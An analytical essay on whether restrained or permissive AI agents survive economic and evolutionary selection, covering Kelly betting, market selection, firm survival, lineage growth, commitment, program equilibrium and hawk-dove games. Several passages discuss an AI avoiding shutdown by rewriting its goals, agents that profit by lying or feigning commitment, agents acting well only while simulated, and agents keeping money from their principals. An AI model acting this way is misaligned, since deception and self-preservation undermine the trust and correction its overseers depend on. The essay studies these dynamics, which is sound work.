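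Laibson and Yariv prove that in a competitive market no such consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. They assume that her satisfaction on each day depends only on that day's consumption, and they don't directly address agents that cannot rank their options. But the same competition should push the broker's $10 fee down towards the cost of arranging the swap. An agent that relies on this protection must avoid markets with a single powerful dealer, which may be hard if one company runs the platform where AI agents trade.

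Even with many dealers, somebody has to pay for each transaction. Yariv and Laibson (2004) found in *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the work, that with transaction costs, losing trades of this kind are plausible only when people misjudge their own future behaviour. The woman in the example wouldn't pay a fee to move food from tomorrow to the day after if she knew that she would pay another to move it back. A non-maximizer can therefore protect itself fairly cheaply if it can predict when it will use its options, but not if it uses them at random.

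### Staking everything on a good bet

A maximizer of expected wealth is safe from money pumps, but it will almost certainly go broke if it keeps finding favourable bets, because it stakes everything on each one. Suppose it can repeatedly bet any amount of its wealth on heads, using a coin that it knows lands heads 60% of the time. It gains the amount staked if it wins and loses that amount otherwise. Each dollar staked becomes $1.20 on average, so after ten rounds the maximizer has, on average, about six times its original wealth. But it has a 99.4% chance of ending up with nothing and a 0.6% chance of ending up with 1,024 times its original wealth.

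An agent that stakes 20% in each round multiplies its wealth by 1.2 when it wins and by 0.8 when it loses. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.020,

or about 2% a round. After 100 rounds it would typically have more than seven times its original wealth. This is the best it can do. For an even bet that it wins with probability p, an agent grows fastest by staking a fraction 2p − 1 of its wealth, a special case of a formula that John Kelly published in 1956.

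The careful bettor passes over the act with the highest expected wealth, but it is still a maximizer. It succeeds because it maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, which here means staking 20% each round, and an agent that staked more or less would fall behind. The wealth of an agent that staked 40% would shrink by about 0.2% a round, while the wealth of one that staked 10% would grow by only 1.5% a round. After 1,000 rounds of the same bets, the agent staking 10% would typically have less than 1% of the wealth that it and the careful bettor held between them, though luck would still put it ahead about one time in twenty.

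The argument also depends on the agent being unable to spread its risks. Suppose an owner ran 10,000 copies, had each bet on a different coin, and divided all their money equally after every round. About 6,000 copies would win each round, so the owner could stake everything and grow by very nearly 20% a round.

### Which traders keep their wealth

In real markets the odds change, because prices depend on what everyone else believes. Suppose traders can buy two securities, one paying a dollar if it rains tomorrow and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't. The true chance of rain is 60%, but most traders think it is 50%, so both securities cost 50 cents. A trader who puts 60% of her savings into the first and 40% into the second multiplies her savings by 1.2 if it rains and by 0.8 if it doesn't, just like the careful bettor. As she gets richer, her purchases push the prices towards 60 and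 40 cents, and her advantage disappears.

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that a trader who divides savings according to the true probabilities, and saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else, eventually owns everything if nobody else's rule does as well. But they also found that rational traders can lose. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) explains that some people rationally choose portfolios that don't grow the fastest, and that traders whose rules make no sense as rational choices can drive them out of the market.

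*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) later modeled traders who plan their savings and investments together. It assumed complete markets, in which traders can bet on or insure against every possible event. A trader's survival then depends only on patience and accurate beliefs. Attitudes to risk make no difference, because traders can adjust how much they save as well as what they buy.

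When events are independent and traders never revise their beliefs, a trader's prospects depend on the quantity

log β − D(p, q),

where β is the discount factor, meaning the weight a trader gives to the next period compared with this one, p is the true probability of rain and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. D is a measure of how wrong the trader is, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

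D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The penalty for mistaken beliefs is zero when the trader's probability q equals the true probability p, and it grows as q moves away from p. For a trader who believes the chance is 50% when it is 60%, the penalty is 0.020, the same as the careful bettor's growth rate. A trader's total is the logarithm of their discount factor minus this penalty, and in the long run a trader with a lower total than another loses everything. A trader with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95 will outlast that mistaken trader if the mistaken trader's discount factor is 0.96, but will lose if it is 0.98.

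An agent that spends more than its rivals each period on its own projects therefore risks elimination, as an impatient trader does, even if its beliefs are perfect. But an agent that saves as much as its rivals and judges probabilities equally well can be more cautious than they are and still survive.

These results have limits. Massari (2013), *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems, which stated a general condition for a trader's share of wealth to vanish when traders learn and differ in patience. The simple case above, in which nobody learns, doesn't rely on that theorem. Blume and Easley themselves showed that when markets are incomplete, selection can favor traders with mistaken beliefs. If some traders are foolishly optimistic about an asset and push up its price, others may sensibly consume more now and save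 less, and so lose their wealth to the optimists. Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey, explains that attitudes to risk matter again if the economy grows or shrinks without limit.

The same survey covers traders who don't maximize expected utility. Scott Condie studied traders who dislike unknown odds. They consider a range of probabilities and choose the investment that does best in the worst case. If the economy as a whole faces no risk, they can survive alongside expected utility maximizers with correct beliefs, but they don't affect prices in the long run. If the economy does face risk, whoever bears it earns a return. The cautious traders either leave that return to others or invest as if they held mistaken beliefs. Either way, they are eventually driven out if the true probabilities lie well inside the range they consider.

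### Firms that go bankrupt by maximizing profit

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat firms as profit maximizers because firms that don't maximize go out of business. Three years earlier, Armen Alchian had made the more careful claim that a firm needs only to make a profit and do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. If nobody in a market maximizes profit, a permissive agent can survive there without matching a perfect maximizer.

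*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) describes a market in which the firms that fail are the profit maximizers. In its model, a firm's earnings fluctuate at random. The manager decides how much of the firm's money to pay out, and the firm fails for good if its capital falls to zero. The paper defines profit as the expected total of all payments out of the firm, with later payments counting for less. It couldn't use earnings instead, because a manager who maximized expected earnings would never pay anything out.

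A profit-maximizing manager keeps all earnings until the firm's capital reaches a certain level, then pays out everything above it, because the protection from keeping another dollar is then worth less to the owners than the dollar itself. The firm's reserves therefore never exceed that level, and however high it is, a long enough run of losses will use them up. Such a run is bound to come if the firm keeps operating, so the profit maximizer is certain to fail, and the average time until it does is finite.

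A firm that pays out a steady amount below its average earnings can build up reserves without limit. If it earns m a year on average, pays out w, starts with capital y, and its yearly earnings have variance s, it has a probability of

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

of never failing, as long as w is less than m. Suppose it earns $10 million in an average year, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and starts with $50 million. If it pays out $8 million a year, it has an 86% chance of surviving forever. At $9 million the chance falls to 63%, and at $10 million to zero.

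Dutta and Radner argue that firms that don't maximize profit can still attract investors, because some firms are more productive than others. If a firm could earn its investors 12% and the market requires only 8%, its manager can use up some of the difference and still attract funds. Only firms that can barely meet the market rate have to maximize. If managers' behavior varies enough, some of the firms that get funding will be able to last, and after a long time practically all the survivors will be firms that did not maximize profit, even if new firms keep arriving.

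The model makes three important assumptions: every available line of business carries some risk, returns diminish as the firm grows, and a firm that runs out of money can't raise more. If investors could rescue a profitable firm after a bad year, low reserves would be much less dangerous. Takeovers might also change the result, since someone could buy a firm that was holding too much cash. Blume and Easley found that in a different model, where firms grow only by reinvesting their earnings, only profit maximizers remain once the market settles down. But the market may never settle, and then inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

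A firm can also fail without its owners losing their wealth. Owners who received large payments before a bankruptcy may have invested them elsewhere and be richer than the owners of a firm that survived. The same distinction applies to AI agents. A firm is most likely to survive if it pays out nothing, so selection for survival alone could favour agents that keep money instead of handing it to the people they work for. Such an agent would hardly be safe, even though it would not be a profit maximizer in Dutta and Radner's sense.

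### Copies that share the same risk

Copies of an AI model can go extinct together if they all behave alike. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies a model of evolution to agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to share a confidential document that somebody urgently wants. The paper uses "lineage" to mean a population of copies, which could be all the running copies of a model or its successive versions.

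In each generation, all the copies face the same situation, and each either completes the task or follows the rule. The environment then rewards one of these choices, the same one for every copy. Each copy that made the rewarded choice produces m new copies, and the others produce none. In the paper's example, the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%.

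A copy that always pursues the task has the best chance of success, 80%. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies the first time the environment rewards following the rule, which happens after five generations on average. If every copy always follows the rule, the lineage dies even sooner, the first time the environment rewards the task.

Suppose instead that a share f of the copies pursues the task. The lineage grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and by m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct, so its long-run growth rate is

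log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f).

The lineage grows fastest when f is 0.8, because its copies then divide themselves in the same proportions as the rewards. Any single copy then succeeds only 68% of the time: there is a 64% chance that it pursues the task and the environment rewards the task, and a 4% chance that it follows the rule and the environment rewards conduct. If each successful copy produces two more, the possible mixtures compare as follows.

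| Share of copies pursuing the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Typical growth of the lineage per generation | Growth regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.193 |
| 80% | 68% | +21% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | +16% | 0.044 |
| 99% | 79.4% | −21% | 0.429 |
| 100% | 80% | dies out | infinite |

Growth regret is the growth rate a lineage gives up by not using the best mixture. Brennan and colleagues prove that it equals D(p, f), the same divergence that measures how wrong a trader is. Here p is how often the environment rewards the task, and f is how often the copies pursue it. A lineage with a regret of 0.044 falls behind the best one by about 4.3% per generation, and after 100 generations it is typically about 1% as large. Small errors slow growth very little, because doubling a small error roughly quadruples the regret. With 81% of copies on the task instead of 80%, the lineage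 would still be 97% as large as the best one after 100 generations. If an agent meets several kinds of situation, its overall regret is the average of its regret in each kind, weighted by how often that kind occurs.

The lineage is like the trader who puts 60% of her savings on rain, with copies in place of dollars. It survives because some copies win whatever the outcome.

This advantage comes entirely from the shared risk. The idea is from Brennan and Lo (2011). *The Origin of Behavior* uses it to explain why animals and people often vary their choices when sticking to one would bring a higher average reward. If each copy faced its own independent reward, about 80% of task-pursuing copies would succeed in every generation, and the lineage would do best if they all pursued the task. With two new copies for each success, it would grow by 60% per generation, against 36% for the 80/20 mixture.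 If the reward is common to all copies only half of the time, the lineage does best when 88% of copies pursue the task. Companies that deploy AI agents face both kinds of risk. A regulator may ban a model everywhere at once, but customers usually judge their own copies separately.

Extinction also depends on unsuccessful copies leaving no successors. In the 80/20 example, if they left at least a quarter as many successors as successful copies, the lineage would do best by putting every copy on the task, even if the risk were fully shared. So a customer who gives an agent a bad review but keeps using it does much less to protect good conduct than one who switches it off.

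### When holding back pays

Having a second goal doesn't guarantee that an agent's lineage will survive. Suppose an agent adds up the value of the task and the value of good conduct, with fixed weights, and always takes the act with the higher total. All its copies make the same choice in a given situation, so if the environment sometimes rewards the other choice, the lineage dies out. Brennan and colleagues also consider agents that turn the weighted totals into probabilities, so some copies choose each act. These agents survive, but a valuable enough task can outweigh good conduct even where people never reward the task. Scheffler's prerogative has a similar weakness, since it also lapses when the stakes are high enough.

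An agent can do better than one with fixed weights by recording how often the environment has rewarded the task in each kind of situation, and pursuing the task about that often. In a simulated world of 144 situations, the best fixed weights had a regret of 0.074, while an agent that kept these records had reduced its regret to 0.005 after 20,000 generations. Where people never reward the task, the agent learns almost never to pursue it, but later retraining can undo this, and a built-in prohibition may sometimes be safer.

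A moral option permits an agent to divide its choices in this way, but doesn't determine how often or when it should hold back. Suppose people always reward good conduct in 20% of situations and always reward doing the task in the other 80%, and the agent can tell which situation it is in. If it holds back only in that 20%, every copy succeeds every time. If it holds back at random a fifth of the time, it has the right overall frequency but a regret of 0.5, so it falls behind by nearly 40% per generation.

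The shop agent's restraint is likely to be somewhere in between. It spares its rival because it cares about the rival or because its principles allow it to, and neither reason has much to do with what makes a lineage grow. If customers punish predatory agents in exactly the cases where this one holds back, it will outcompete a maximizer of short-term profit. If they don't notice or don't care, each contract it gives away is a loss. The agents that win in these models all come close to maximizing the growth of their wealth, their chance of survival or the growth of their lineage. A permissive agent can match them only as far as its restraint happens to serve the same end.

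## When visible restraint earns more than maximizing

Suppliers, customers and rivals respond to an agent's principles, unlike coin tosses or the weather. If a supplier knows that an agent running a shop pays its debts even when it could get away without paying, the supplier may deliver goods on credit, while a profit maximizer that everybody expects to cheat has to pay in advance. The credit may be worth more to the agent than the chance to cheat.

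An agent gains from restraint only if others can predict its behavior and respond in a way that helps it. It needs a commitment, meaning a limit on its future choices that others can see and rely on. Such a limit doesn't have to make the agent nicer. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that limiting one's own choices can be an advantage, as when a visible readiness to retaliate deters an attack.

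### Two firms and their managers

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If both maximize profit, each sells 4 units. The profit per unit is then 4, so each firm earns 16. Neither can do better alone, since selling either 3 or 5 units would earn it only 15.

Now suppose one firm visibly commits to selling 6 units. The other firm's best response is to sell 3. The profit per unit falls to 3, so the committed firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9. Once the rival has settled on 3 units, the committed firm could earn 20.25 by cutting its own output to 4.5. It earns more than 16 only because the rival believes it won't cut back.

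An owner can make this commitment by hiring a manager and paying her partly for sales. John Vickers showed this in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd showed it independently in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). If only one owner does this, a bonus that makes each sale seem worth 3 more than it is will lead the manager to sell 6 units. But the other owner has the same incentive, and when both choose their bonuses, each settles on 2.4 per unit, sells 4.8 units, and earns about 11.5. Both would earn more if both managers maximized profit, but if only one owner switched back to a profit-maximizing manager, that owner would earn only 10.2.

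Here, a firm earns more by being visibly more aggressive than a profit maximizer, not by being kinder. If one firm were known to hold its output to 3 units out of consideration for its rival, the rival would sell 4.5. The considerate firm would earn 13.5 and the rival 20.25. Similarly, if a shop agent visibly leaves room for its rivals, they may respond by selling more.

Customers gain from the aggression. When both owners pay their managers for sales, customers' benefit, by the standard measure of what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, rises from 32 to 46, while the firms' combined profit falls from 32 to 23. If the firms agreed to sell only 3 units each, each would earn 18 and customers' benefit would fall to 18. So a maximizer of impartial good might prefer the aggressive managers to the considerate ones.

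Fershtman and Judd found the opposite when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. Suppose two shops have goods that cost them nothing, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Two profit maximizers would charge 4 and earn 32 each. If one visibly commits to charging 4.29, the other raises its price to 4.07, and the first earns 32.1 while the other earns 33.2. If both owners give their managers instructions of this kind, both shops charge 4.36 and earn 33.3. Committing to a higher price is profitable because the rival raises its price too, whereas when a firm competing on quantity holds back, its rival expands to fill the gap.

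Two owners whose managers are too aggressive would both gain if they could agree on different instructions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* examines when owners can change their instructions with no risk that any of them ends up worse off than before. For example, they might jointly tell their representatives to ignore some strategies and score outcomes differently.

### Restraint towards agents that show restraint

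The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interested people do better if they become "constrained maximizers". A constrained maximizer keeps its agreements with anyone it expects to do the same, as long as it expects to gain from the arrangement as a whole. A "straight maximizer" breaks any agreement whenever it would gain by doing so.

Suppose two agents agree to exchange goods. If both keep the agreement, each gains $2. If only one keeps it, the cheat gains $3 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gains $1 from what it kept back. Cheating earns $1 more whatever the other does, so two straight maximizers cheat each other and gain $1 each. Two constrained maximizers that recognize each other keep the agreement and gain $2 each.

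Recognition is rarely perfect, and Gauthier worked out how good it has to be. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straight one for its own kind and loses out. On average,

a constrained maximizer gains 1 + rp − (1 − r)q,

a straight maximizer gains 1 + 2rq.

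Constrained maximizers do better than straight maximizers when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is the chance that constrained maximizers recognize each other, q is the chance that they are fooled by a straight maximizer, and r is their share of the population. If they make up half the population, p must be more than three times q. With p at 90% and q at 20%, constrained maximizers gain $1.35 and straight maximizers gain $1.20. If straight maximizers get better at passing for constrained ones and q rises to 40%, straight maximizers gain $1.40 and constrained maximizers only $1.25.

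How well constrained maximizers do depends on their share of the population as well as their skill. With p at 90% and q at 20%, they fall behind if they are less than about 29% of the population, because they meet too few of their own kind to offset their mistakes. A few trustworthy AI agents might therefore fail in a market of cheats, even though they would have thrived if more of them had started together.

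Gauthier also claimed that keeping the agreement is rational even when cheating would benefit the agent more, because it is rational to be the kind of agent that keeps it. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* questions that inference, because a disposition may be worth having even if it sometimes leads to irrational actions. The dispute matters in practice because an agent clever enough to see the advantage of being trustworthy can also reconsider once its partner has delivered. Partners who expect this won't deal with it.

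In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson turned agents like Gauthier's into computer programs and ran tournaments in which they could examine each other before choosing. He found that constrained maximizers cooperate more than they need to, because they cooperate even with agents that would cooperate with anyone. A "reciprocal cooperator" exploits such agents and cooperates only when the other agent's cooperation depends on its own.

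Suppose unconditional cooperators, constrained maximizers and reciprocal cooperators are equally common in the exchange of goods. On average, the unconditional cooperators gain $1.33, the constrained maximizers $2 and the reciprocal cooperators $2.33. The reciprocal cooperators keep their advantage only while there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. An agent that always uses its moral option to be generous is in the same position as an unconditional cooperator, because others can see its restraint perfectly and take advantage of it.

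People can't read each other's programs, but signs of emotion may serve the same purpose. The economist Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that a conscience benefits the person who has it because others can detect it. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating is a safer partner, and blushes, facial expressions and tone of voice are hard to fake. In a 1993 experiment, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before they played a game much like the exchange of goods. The players then predicted better than chance who would cheat.

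Frank expected some cheats to survive alongside honest people, because checking takes effort. Suppose an honest agent can pay 20 cents to ensure it deals only with other honest agents. It then gains $1.80, while an agent that trusts everyone gains $2 multiplied by the share of honest agents. Checking is worthwhile only while that share is below 90%. Above that, honest agents stop checking, and cheats multiply until checking is worthwhile again. Cheaper checking means fewer cheats, but some will remain as long as checking costs anything.

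### Selection when others can see what an agent wants

*What to maximize if you must* (2007), by Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel, proves a result much more general than these examples. It considers agents whose preferences depart from their actual payoffs, for instance because they also care about a rival or are overconfident. In almost every game, and for almost every kind of departure, some amount of it raises the agent's actual payoff because of how opponents respond. A selection process that favours agents with higher payoffs will therefore not produce a population of payoff maximizers. This can remain true even when agents see each other's preferences imperfectly.

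In the two-firm example, a firm that sells 4.1 units instead of 4 loses only 0.01 if its rival's output stays the same, because a small change near the best choice barely changes its profit. But the rival responds by selling 0.05 units fewer, which is worth about 0.2 to the first firm. A small enough departure from maximizing, in the right direction, almost always gains more from the rival's response than it loses directly.

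The departure from maximizing one's own payoff that gives an agent an advantage may be spite. Suppose each agent maximizes its own payoff plus a weight times its rival's payoff, and each knows the other's weight. For the two firms that compete on quantity, the evolutionarily stable weight is minus one third. A population with this weight would resist newcomers with any other. Each firm would give up 1 unit of profit to reduce its rival's by more than 3, and each would earn 13.5 instead of the 16 it would earn if both maximized only their own profit.

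Suppose each of two neighbouring shops brings customers to the other when it advertises. If a shop that advertises an amount x while its neighbour advertises y earns x(12 + y/2 − x), the stable weight is plus one third. Each shop then advertises 9 units instead of 8 and earns 67.5 instead of 64. Each would earn 72 if both gave the other's earnings the same weight as their own, but that weight isn't stable.

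DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton analyse games of this form in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. They argue that such results leave out an important competitor, an agent that commits to a fixed action whatever its opponent wants. Opponents can't push such an agent into a more accommodating choice, and once these agents are possible, altruism or spite is no longer the only stable outcome.

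Simplicity can then determine which agents selection favours. A fixed action takes less thought than working out what an opponent will do, so in a single kind of game, selection leads back to the choices that two payoff maximizers would make. But an agent that faces many kinds of games needs a separate fixed action for each. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations, when the penalty for keeping many separate rules was large enough, the population converged on agents that care to some degree about others' payoffs and work out what to do from that. A general-purpose AI agent also faces many different situations, but a computer can easily store a great many rules, so the penalty may be too small to favour a general concern for others.

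*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows agents to have any preferences. When agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning roughly that the players couldn't earn more by playing differently. For example, in a population where everyone cheats and gains $1 per exchange, a few newcomers might cheat everyone else but keep agreements with each other. They still gain $1 when they meet a cheat, and they gain $2 when they meet each other. Biologists and economists call this the "secret handshake".

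By the same reasoning, the spiteful firms might not last, since managers who recognized each other could each sell 3 units and earn 18. That would benefit the firms but hurt their customers. In these models, an outcome is efficient if it is best for the agents playing the game, who may not include everyone it affects.

DiGiovanni and colleagues doubt that the secret handshake is always available. An agent that treats its own kind differently from strangers is more complex than one that always acts the same way, and if complexity reduces fitness, the more complex agent may be unable to invade.

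### Selection when preferences are hidden

Dekel and colleagues found that if agents can't see each other's preferences at all, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In the exchange of goods, this means everyone cheats. An honest agent that looks just like a cheat gets the same treatment and earns less.

Partial visibility can be enough to change this. Dekel and colleagues showed that even strict equilibria, where anyone who deviates does worse, can become unstable if agents occasionally get a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences. Newcomers can cheat by default and cooperate only when they are certain about each other. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that this doesn't work if the signal is almost uninformative, however often agents receive it. An occasional thorough audit might therefore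 help honest AI agents more than constant weak hints.

Restraint can also survive without any signal if restrained agents meet each other more often than chance would predict. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, describe agents that are partly selfish and partly Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only as you could want everyone to act. If π(x, y) is an agent's payoff when it does x and its partner does y, such an agent maximizes

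(1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x).

The first term is the agent's actual payoff, and the second is what it would earn if its partner acted the same way. The number k is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with k = 0 is an ordinary payoff maximizer, and one with k = 1 chooses based only on what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

Alger and Weibull prove, under some technical conditions, that selection favours a k equal to the "index of assortativity". This index is the chance that an agent of a given type meets its own type, minus the chance that an agent of the other type meets that type, in the limit where the other type is very rare. If the index is k, a rare newcomer that does x while everyone else does y will earn (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x) on average, because a share k of its encounters are effectively with its own kind. The proof works because agents with that k already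 maximize this same quantity, so a newcomer can't do better.

In the exchange of goods, an agent keeps its agreements if k is above one half. In an example that Alger and Weibull use, two honest agents earn 5 each and two cheats earn 3 each. When a cheat meets an honest agent, the cheat earns 7 and the honest agent earns 2. With these payoffs, honesty increases gradually with k. Agents always cheat when k is a quarter or less, keep two thirds of their agreements when k is one half, and keep all of them once k reaches two thirds. If k is zero, this kind of selection leaves only behaviour that payoff maximizers would also choose.

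Even if many AI agents are copies of the same honest model, that alone doesn't keep cheats out. If 90% of shop agents are copies of one honest model and agents meet at random, an honest agent and a cheat both have a 90% chance of meeting an honest partner, so the index is zero and a cheat can still invade. Honest agents need to deal with honest partners more often than cheats do, for example because a company uses the same model for its shops and its suppliers.

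Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given, but agents often choose whom to deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that a theory of how preferences evolve is incomplete unless it covers this choice, because preferences affect who deals with whom, and who deals with whom affects which preferences do well. If suppliers seek out honest shops, honest agents create their own assortment. But suppliers must then be able to tell which shops are honest, so visibility matters again.

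### Agents that can read each other's code

Software can be visible in a way that people can't. In *Program equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player writes a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. One program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, even if they will never meet again. If one player changed the program in order to cheat, the two programs would no longer match, and both would defect.

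This does not guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, because neither player would gain by submitting something else. Tennenholtz proved that programs that can read each other's code can support any outcome, fair or unfair, that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

The identity test is also fragile, since two programs that differ only by an extra space would cheat each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does. But if both try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. To avoid this, Caspar Oesterheld (2019) suggested a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the simulations go about 20 levels deep on average before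 one of the programs cooperates outright. Every level above copies it, so both cooperate. Against a program that always cheats, Oesterheld's program loses out only 5% of the time.

Today's AI agents are much harder to read than these programs because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can reliably translate into a list of intentions. Two agents could use Tennenholtz's identity test, comparing digital fingerprints to check that they run the same model with the same instructions. But identical agents may still act differently if their owners later send them different private messages. Simulating an opponent is also risky if the opponent can recognize the simulation and behave well only while it lasts.

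### An AI that rewrites its own goals

An agent might go further and change what it wants. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström (2020) describe an AI that cares only about making paperclips and fears that its programmers will switch it off. If the programmers can see its goals, it may rewrite those goals to give real weight to their welfare, because it expects to make more paperclips as a partly benevolent AI than if it were switched off.

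Such a change makes sense for an AI only if it cares how others will treat it, others can see at least part of its goals, and the change leaves it better off by the standard of its existing goals. An AI that is already more powerful than everyone else has no such reason to change.

The ability to change goals also makes an ordinary reputation less valuable. People trust a firm with a good record partly because it would lose so much by cheating. An AI that could cheat and then win back trust by visibly rewriting its goals has less to lose. Once everybody knows that an AI could make itself honest, declining to do so also looks suspicious.

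But complete honesty isn't always an advantage. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so an attacker who hears nothing knows the castle is weak. If the defender loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, this AI loses 50 on average, while one that everyone knows might lie loses only 10.

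Competition for trust could also destroy the values that an AI started with. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs that struggle to survive and meet a random partner every day. The more weight an AI gives to treating its partners well, compared with its original goals, the more resources it gets. So each AI has to give its partners slightly more weight than its rivals do, until almost nothing remains of its original goals. They could agree on a limit, but each would be tempted to exceed it secretly. The survivors might be very reliable partners, but an original goal of leaving room for humans would be as much of a handicap as a goal of making paperclips.

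### A permission is not a promise

Most of these benefits go to agents that others can predict, and a moral option makes an agent less predictable. Suppose a supplier gains $20 if the shop agent pays for a delivery and loses $80 if it doesn't. The supplier should deliver only if it is more than 80% sure of payment. An agent constrained not to cheat easily meets this standard. If an agent with a moral option pays 70% of the time, the supplier would lose $10 on average by delivering, so it refuses. That agent does no better than a known cheat with suppliers who check, and it does worse with those who never check, because it usually pays them and the cheat never does.

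Reading the agent's principles doesn't help the supplier much, because the supplier needs to know what the agent will do and the principles show only what it is permitted to do. A long record of payment might be enough if the agent uses its option consistently. But an agent that decides case by case, perhaps by weighing its owner's interests against the supplier's, can have a good record and still behave differently when the stakes change.

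An option does have one advantage over a duty to maximize impartial good. If the $80 would do more good as a donation to famine relief, a maximizer of impartial good must keep it from the supplier, unless the damage to its reputation would outweigh the benefit. It therefore can't sincerely promise to pay no matter what happens. An agent with an option is permitted to keep such a promise, but the option doesn't require it to. A developer could add that requirement with a narrow constraint against breaking promises. The agent could then still choose whether to hold back, and could bind itself whenever a partner was willing to pay for certainty.

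A profit maximizer can do the same thing if it can bind itself visibly. It would promise exactly as much restraint as its partners would pay for. Partners therefore reward the commitment, and an agent that would have held back anyway earns nothing extra.

The greatest reward may go to an agent that only appears to be committed. A perfect impostor would gain $3 from every honest partner, while honest agents gain only $2 from each other. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, modelled this by letting the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. In their model, intelligence itself lowers an agent's payoff, but it sometimes allows the agent to mislead less sophisticated opponents about what it wants. When everyone plays the same way, an outcome is stable essentially only if it is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium. Two shops that both gain by using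 the same payment system meet this standard, but two agents that keep a bargain when either could profit by cheating do not. Heller and Mohlin also found stable populations in which agents differ in their behaviour and their ability to deceive. Some outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria survive in these populations, so deception needn't eliminate all restraint of this kind.

When the stakes are high, a good record is weak evidence that an agent isn't an impostor. Suppose a shop agent gains $2 on each honest deal, and would gain only $1 a deal if suppliers stopped trusting it. If it expects to make several more deals, cheating for an extra $1 isn't worthwhile, but cheating for an extra $500 is worthwhile unless it expects to make more than 500. An honest agent and a patient cheat would have identical records until a large enough opportunity came along, and those rare opportunities matter most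 for AI safety.

An agent also gains from visible restraint only when the restraint benefits someone who can offer something in return. Suppliers reward an agent for paying them, and two shops may reward each other for keeping prices high. An agent that spares people who have nothing to trade may get no reward from anyone in the market. Even those who can reward the agent now may lose that power if it becomes rich or strong enough to do without them.

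## Whether restrained agents lose in conflict

A rival does not need to win customers or earn trust if it can take what it wants by force, for example by breaking into a competitor's servers and disabling them. The standard model of such contests is the hawk-dove game. It grew out of a 1973 paper by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price on why animals so often settle disputes without serious injury.

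Suppose two agents meet and both want a block of computing power worth 4. A hawk fights for it. A dove shares it with another dove but retreats if it meets a hawk. The loser of a fight suffers damage worth 10. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each loses 3 on average.

| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gains | −3 | 4 |
| Dove gains | 0 | 2 |

If a share h of the population are hawks, then on average

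a hawk gains 4 − 7h,

a dove gains 2 − 2h.

A lone hawk among doves gains twice as much as they do, so hawks spread. But as hawks become more common, they meet each other more often, and once they make up 40% of the population they do no better than doves. Doves still make up the other 60%, even though they lose every confrontation with a hawk. At that point both gain an average of 1.2 per meeting, compared with 2 if everyone were a dove.

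This holds only if losing a fight does enough harm. If the loser lost 3 instead of 10, two hawks would each gain 0.5 on average, more than the 0 a dove gets by retreating. Hawks would then replace all the doves, and everyone would gain an average of 0.5 instead of 2. Losing may do AI agents this little harm if they can restore damaged copies from backups.

Doves also need to be able to escape. If a hawk can strike before a dove retreats, the dove suffers the full damage of 10, while another hawk in its place would lose only 3. Hawks then take over again, even though they lose 3 every time they meet each other.

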